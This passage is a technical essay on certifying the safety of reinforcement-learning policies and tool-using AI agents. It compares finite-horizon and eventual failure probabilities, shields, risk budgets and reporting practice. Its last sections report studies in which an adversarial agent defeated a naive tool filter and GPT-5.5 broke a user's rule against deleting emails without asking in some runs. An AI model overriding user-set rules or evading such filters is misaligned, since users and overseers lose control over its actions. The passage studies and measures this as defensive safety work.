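Errors in the model also tend to matter more over longer periods. Baheri and Wei describe an agent's situation by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it may write files, and assume that nothing else in its history affects what happens after a given action. If the outcome probabilities do vary with the rest of the history, by at most $\eta$ in total absolute difference, a cautious tester has to add up to $T\eta/2$ to the certified risk for a task of $T$ steps. With $\eta = 0.01$, this is 5 percentage points for 10 steps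 and 50 points for 100 steps. At 200 steps it reaches 100 points, so the certificate no longer rules out any level of risk.

### When nobody will stop the policy

The length of a test often reflects the cost of running it or a software default, such as the 1,000-step limit in walking simulators, and has little to do with how long the policy will be used.

The choice of $H$ also gives the tester too much influence over the result. With a 5% limit, policy B passes at every horizon up to 174 steps and fails at every longer one, so a developer who wants it to pass can shorten the test. A limit on the eventual probability removes this choice. A policy that meets it also meets the same limit over any period of use, so nobody has to predict how long the policy will be used.

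The choice of criterion also depends on the kind of harm. If a collision only breaks a crate, the owner can weigh the number of broken crates against the value of the work. But if a failure kills someone or destroys the only copy of a database, a long safe run beforehand does not make up for it, so the owner needs to know the probability that such a failure ever happens while the policy is in use.

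A finite horizon is justified if someone will withdraw or re-examine the policy when the horizon ends. Otherwise, a low $h_H$ is not enough to call the policy safe, and the eventual probability of failure shows how much risk remains. If that probability is 1 for every candidate policy, the tester needs to measure how soon failures occur.

### Hazard rates and mean time to failure

Byl and Tedrake took this approach to walking robots in *Metastable Walking Machines* (2009). On randomly rough ground, such a robot almost surely falls eventually, but it may walk for a very long time first, so they judged controllers by the average time before a fall.

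Industrial safety standards also use rates. IEC 61508, the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems, defines four levels of reliability. For a safety function in continuous use, the average frequency of dangerous failures must be below one per 100,000 hours at the lowest level and one per 100 million hours at the highest.

Once policy B's robot is working, the mean time to a collision is 2,000 steps. If a step takes 10 seconds, that is about 5.6 hours. The resulting rate of 0.18 collisions per hour is about 18,000 times the loosest limit in IEC 61508. The standard's limits apply to failures of protective equipment, not to collisions in general, so the comparison gives only a sense of scale.

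If the hazard rate is constant, about 63% of runs fail by the mean time to failure, so a mean of 2,000 steps does not make the first 2,000 steps safe. To keep the probability of failure within 5%, the period of use must not exceed about a twentieth of the mean, or roughly 100 steps for a robot already working under policy B.

The mean time to a collision can also mislead. Under policy A it is infinite, because two thirds of working robots retire to the dock and never collide. If a tester averaged only over the runs that end in a collision, the mean would be about 667 steps. Policy A would then look three times worse than policy B, although the risk per pass is the same and a working robot is a third as likely to collide eventually under A. The runs that collide under A do so earlier because the robots that would have collided later have already docked.

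The mean also doesn't show how the risk is spread over time. The drifting robot, which hits a shelf after ten slips, takes 200 steps on average to do so. Its probability of colliding within 100 steps is 2.8%, compared with 39% for a robot with the same mean and a constant hazard rate. A hazard rate is a good summary only if it is roughly constant over the period of use.

### Setting the limit for the whole period of use

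A limit has to cover every occasion on which the policy can fail. Suppose the warehouse runs the robot for 250 shifts a year, each starting afresh from S, and accepts a 5% probability of any collision in the year. The limit for one shift is then

$$1 - 0.95^{1/250} \approx 0.0205\%.$$

Policy A's risk in a 100-step shift is 2.7%, more than 130 times as high. If ten robots use the same policy, the limit for each shift falls by another factor of ten.

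A lower limit also requires much more testing. A tester who relies only on sampled runs needs about 14,600 shifts without a failure to support the limit for one robot's full year at 95% confidence, and about 146,000 for ten robots. A 5% limit per shift would take only 59 such shifts. A tester with a model can compute such small probabilities directly, but the results are only as accurate as the model.

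### A limit that starts again at every step

Research on shields, which override an agent's dangerous actions, gives some evidence of how much the horizon matters. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) compute each action's highest probability of staying safe for the next $h$ steps. By default, the shield allows actions whose probability is at least 95%. If there are none, it allows those within one percentage point of the safest action's probability.

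They trained agents with different values of $h$ in five environments. In "crossroads", the agent chooses between two roads of 100 steps, and the road with the higher reward is dangerous. In "gravity", it collects rewards at checkpoints close to a gravity well that can pull it in. The percentages are the probability that the trained policy has an unsafe episode, averaged over 100 repetitions:

| Steps ahead | Crossroads: unsafe | Gravity: unsafe | Gravity: reward |
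|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1% | 47.1% | 24.61 |
| 25 | 40.1% | 21.5% | 22.16 |
| 75 | 40.1% | 6.9% | 13.55 |
| 100 | 0.0% | 4.0% | 8.27 |
| 200 | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.24 |

In crossroads, the shield has no effect until its horizon covers the whole road. The paper describes a risk at every step of the dangerous road, but if that risk were constant and added up to 40.1%, the total would exceed 5% within 11 steps, and a shield with $h = 25$ would have blocked it. Most of the danger is therefore probably near the end of the road. In gravity, a longer horizon steadily reduces the risk but also removes nearly all the reward. In a third environment, where one aircraft must avoid another, episodes end after 20 steps, and the results are the same for every $h$ from 25 upwards.

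A longer horizon does not solve another problem. The shield of Brorholt and colleagues ignores the risk that the agent has already taken, which they accept to keep the computation manageable. Suppose the warehouse robot can return from W2 by a safe aisle or by a shortcut with a 4% risk of collision. Each time, the shield calculates the risk of taking the shortcut once and behaving as safely as possible afterwards. The result is 4%, so it allows the shortcut. On the next pass it does the same calculation and allows the shortcut again. A robot that goes to work and always takes the shortcut collides with probability

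$$1 - 0.96^{49} \approx 86\%$$

within 100 steps and 98% within 200. Every single decision met the 5% limit. Setting $h$ to infinity would change nothing, because the calculation still assumes that each risk is the last.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) sets a limit on the eventual probability and shows what a shield needs to remember to enforce it. In one example, the process passes through three states. In each of the first two, the agent can choose between a safe action and one with a 10% risk, and the third carries an unavoidable 10% risk. If the limit is 20%, the agent may take one risky action, for a total risk of 19%, but not both, which would raise the total to 27.1%. A shield that uses only the current state cannot enforce this, because in the second state it has no record of what the agent did in the first.

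Even a complete record is not always enough. Suppose the environment sends the agent to one of two rooms with equal probability, and each room has a safe action and one that certainly fails. With a limit of 50%, a policy may choose the failing action in one room but not in both. A shield that observes the agent in the first room cannot tell what the agent would have done in the second. If the shield blocks the failing action there, it interferes with a policy that fails only in that room and is therefore within the limit. If it allows the failing action in both rooms, a policy that chooses it in both fails with probability 1. Heck and colleagues prove that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment where no shield can both guarantee safety and never interfere with a safe policy.

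The difficulty arises because the shield has to work for unknown policies. A tester with a frozen policy can examine what the policy does in both rooms. If the owner will also use a shield, the tester should build the induced chain from the policy and the shield together, including any memory the shield has.

### Carrying the remaining risk forward

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the renewed limit by adding a number called the safety level to the state. It starts at the limit on the eventual probability. Before each action, the agent assigns a level to every possible next state. The average of these levels, weighted by the transition probabilities, must not exceed the current level. Each level must be at least the smallest failure probability that any policy could achieve from that state, or a close upper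 estimate of it.

In the three-state example, the agent starts with a level of 20%. If it takes the first risky action and survives, at most 11.1% remains, because $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.111 \approx 0.2$. The second risky action would need 19%, so the shield blocks it. If the agent takes the safe action first, it keeps the full 20% and may take the risky action afterwards.

The guarantee has no time limit because the safety level acts as a barrier function. The level never rises on average and must be 1 in every unsafe state. The method requires the transition probabilities that matter for safety, but not the rewards.

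*RECREG* divides the limit over time instead. At step $t$, the agent's own action may go ahead only if the probability of ever failing, when a cautious backup policy takes over immediately afterwards, is below a budget $\varepsilon_t$. Otherwise the backup policy acts. The budgets must satisfy

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \varepsilon_t \le \varepsilon, \qquad\text{for example}\qquad \varepsilon_t = \frac{6\,\varepsilon}{\pi^2 (t+1)^2}.$$

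With $\varepsilon = 5\%$, the example series allows 3.04% at the first step, 0.76% at the second and about three in a million at the hundredth. The total never exceeds 5%, however long the process runs.

Suppose the warehouse robot can choose at W2 between another round, with a collision risk of 0.1%, and docking safely, as the backup policy does. It first decides at W2 at step 2, where the budget is 0.34%, and again at step 4, where it is 0.12%. At step 6 the budget is 0.06%, so the robot has to dock after two more rounds, with a total collision risk of about 0.2% when 5% is permitted. Dividing the limit evenly over 100 steps is even more restrictive here, because the budget of 0.05% per step doesn't allow a single round, although 49 rounds would carry a total risk of only 4.8%. With a safety level carried forward, the robot could make 51 rounds.

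The theorem behind these budgets needs a correction. It states that the total failure probability is at most $\varepsilon$ if the backup policy's initial failure probability is below $\varepsilon$, but the budgets add to any initial risk that is unavoidable. If every policy faces a 4% risk on the first step, as policy C does, the later budgets in the example series still add almost 2%, so the total could reach about 5.9%. The guarantee holds if the backup policy's initial failure probability plus all the budgets is at most $\varepsilon$, because each permitted action can raise the probability of failure after a permanent switch to the backup policy by no more than its budget.

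Because fixed budgets are so conservative, *RECREG* also describes a remaining budget that the program updates during the run. The program subtracts only the risk of failing at the next step and adjusts the rest for having survived. In the warehouse this also allows 51 rounds, but it could miss a delayed failure. Suppose an action has a 4% chance of sending the robot down a road it cannot leave, where it crashes 150 steps later. The risk at the next step is zero, so on this description the budget stays at 5%, and a robot that avoided the road could take the same chance repeatedly. The safety level of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues counts the crash as soon as it becomes unavoidable.

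RECREG earned more reward than the safety-level shield in each of four small environments with known transition probabilities. Both kept to the limits within sampling error. In the media-streaming task, which required a 96% probability of safety, RECREG achieved 95.1%, with a reported uncertainty of 0.9 points, and the safety-level shield achieved 99.0%. *RECREG* attributes the difference in reward to the large number of choices that the safety-level method gives the agent, which make the agent harder to train.

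### Does some finite horizon reveal every unsafe action?

RECREG limits the eventual probability, but when the transition probabilities are unknown, the program estimates risks over a finite horizon. This assumes there is a horizon $H^*$ at which every action whose eventual risk exceeds its budget has already exceeded it. The paper gives two examples in which the danger has a deadline: a car that can no longer stop before an obstacle and a submarine that fails to surface before its oxygen runs out.

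In a finite chain with a fixed backup policy, the assumption almost always holds. Every state and action whose eventual probability is above the budget has a crossing horizon, and $H^*$ can be the largest of these. The only exception is an action whose eventual probability exactly equals the budget but whose finite-horizon probability stays below it at every horizon.

But $H^*$ can be very large. If policy B were the backup policy and the budget were 5%, the program would need 175 steps to detect the danger from S. If the collision risk per pass were one in a million, the program would need about 174,000 steps, although the eventual probability would still be 60%. RECREG's guarantee requires a number of visits to each state and action that grows with the square of $H^*$, so that number would increase about a million-fold.

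Nobody can tell which of these horizons is right without knowing the environment. *RECREG* suggests increasing $H^*$ until the system is safe enough, or setting it to the number of stages a violation of the safety rule must pass through. The rule "never collide" has only one such stage, and a one-step horizon gives a risk of zero at S and 0.1% at W2. The assumption is reasonable for dangers with a deadline, but it gives little protection against small recurring hazards.

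### AI agents that use tools

Baheri and Wei place a filter between a language model and its tools. The filter lists the permitted actions for each combination of the yes-or-no facts, always including one that stops the task and hands over to a human. They estimate the transition probabilities from logs and then assume the worst values consistent with those logs, so an action absent from the logs counts as dangerous if it could lead to harm. In a simulated file system whose logs contained no harmful event, a simpler filter that used the estimated probabilities without this adjustment certified zero risk, but an adversarial agent caused harm every time. With the cautious filter, seven agents had no unsafe outcome in 1,050 episodes, while without it the worst of them was unsafe in 84.7% of its episodes. The certificate covers one task of at most 10 steps. If the probability of irreversible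 harm were at the 5% limit in each of 50 independent tasks, the probability of at least one such harm would be 92%.

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, study agents that have repeated opportunities to break a safety rule. In their tests, a user states a rule, such as asking before deleting emails, and returns to the task after a long, harmless conversation. The language model GPT-5.5 completed the task but broke the rule in 1.0% of runs when the user repeated the rule, and in 12.4% when the rule appeared only earlier in the conversation. They prove that if the probability of a violation is at least $\epsilon$ at every opportunity, whatever has happened before, the probability of a violation within $n$ opportunities is at least $1-(1-\epsilon)^n$, so a violation is eventually certain. At 12.4%, the probability would be 73% after ten opportunities, although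 an average over different scenarios does not show that the risk is this high at each opportunity. A violation is also certain if the minimum risks shrink over time but their sum is infinite. If the risks themselves have a finite sum, as RECREG's budgets do, the agent can avoid a violation forever. For example, risks of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on leave a 50% chance that no violation ever occurs. With a guard that restores old rules and checks each action, GPT-5.5 had no violations in 515 runs. Even if these runs were independent, that result would be compatible with a risk of 0.58% per opportunity, or 44% over 100 opportunities.

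### A procedure for the report

A useful report gives both probabilities and enough detail for a reader to apply them to a different period of use. The tester can produce it in five steps:

1. Fix the period of use in steps, count every restart and every copy of the policy, and set the limit for the whole period.
2. Compute $h_H$ for that period. If only sampled runs are available, give an upper bound and its confidence level.
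3. Search the transition graph for the safe-forever set and for the states from which failure is certain. If the states are continuous, look for a robust invariant set inside the safe states.
4. Report $h_\infty$, the undecided probability at $H$ and the crossing horizon. If $h_\infty$ is too hard to compute, give the range from $h_H$ to $h_H$ plus the undecided probability. If even that is unavailable, say that the eventual probability has no known upper bound below 1.
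5. State how long a step lasts, what happens at a time limit or after a failure, whether the policy samples its actions or takes the most probable one, and which shields or fallback rules can change its actions. Add any assumptions about the smallest transition probability or the largest disturbance.

For a sample report, suppose the warehouse wants to use one robot for 1,000 steps with a 5% limit on the probability of a collision. The robot starts in S, nobody resets it, and it picks its actions by the same rule as in the model. The report for the three policies is then:

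| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision within 1,000 steps | 15.5% | 23.6% | 4% |
| Still undecided at step 1,000 | 13.4% | 36.4% | 0% |
| Collision eventually | 20% | 60% | 4% |
| Graph test | working robot may still dock | collision certain once working | every run ends after one step |
| Crossing horizon for 5% | 193 | 175 | none |
| Mean time to collision once working | infinite | 2,000 steps | never works |
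| Runs in which the robot works | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| Result for 1,000 steps | fail | fail | pass |

The last two rows should be read together, because policy C passes only by doing no work. A manager who needs the work done can use the crossing horizon as a deadline for withdrawing a policy. Policy A stays within the limit if staff permanently withdraw it after 192 steps, and policy B if they withdraw it after 174.

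Resets can reverse the ranking. If staff split the same 1,000 steps into ten shifts and return the robot to S at the start of each, the probability of at least one collision is 24% under policy A, 25% under policy B and 34% under policy C. Policy C becomes the most dangerous because its robot takes the 4% risk on the way to the dock ten times. If the shifts continue without end, all three policies have an eventual collision probability of 1.
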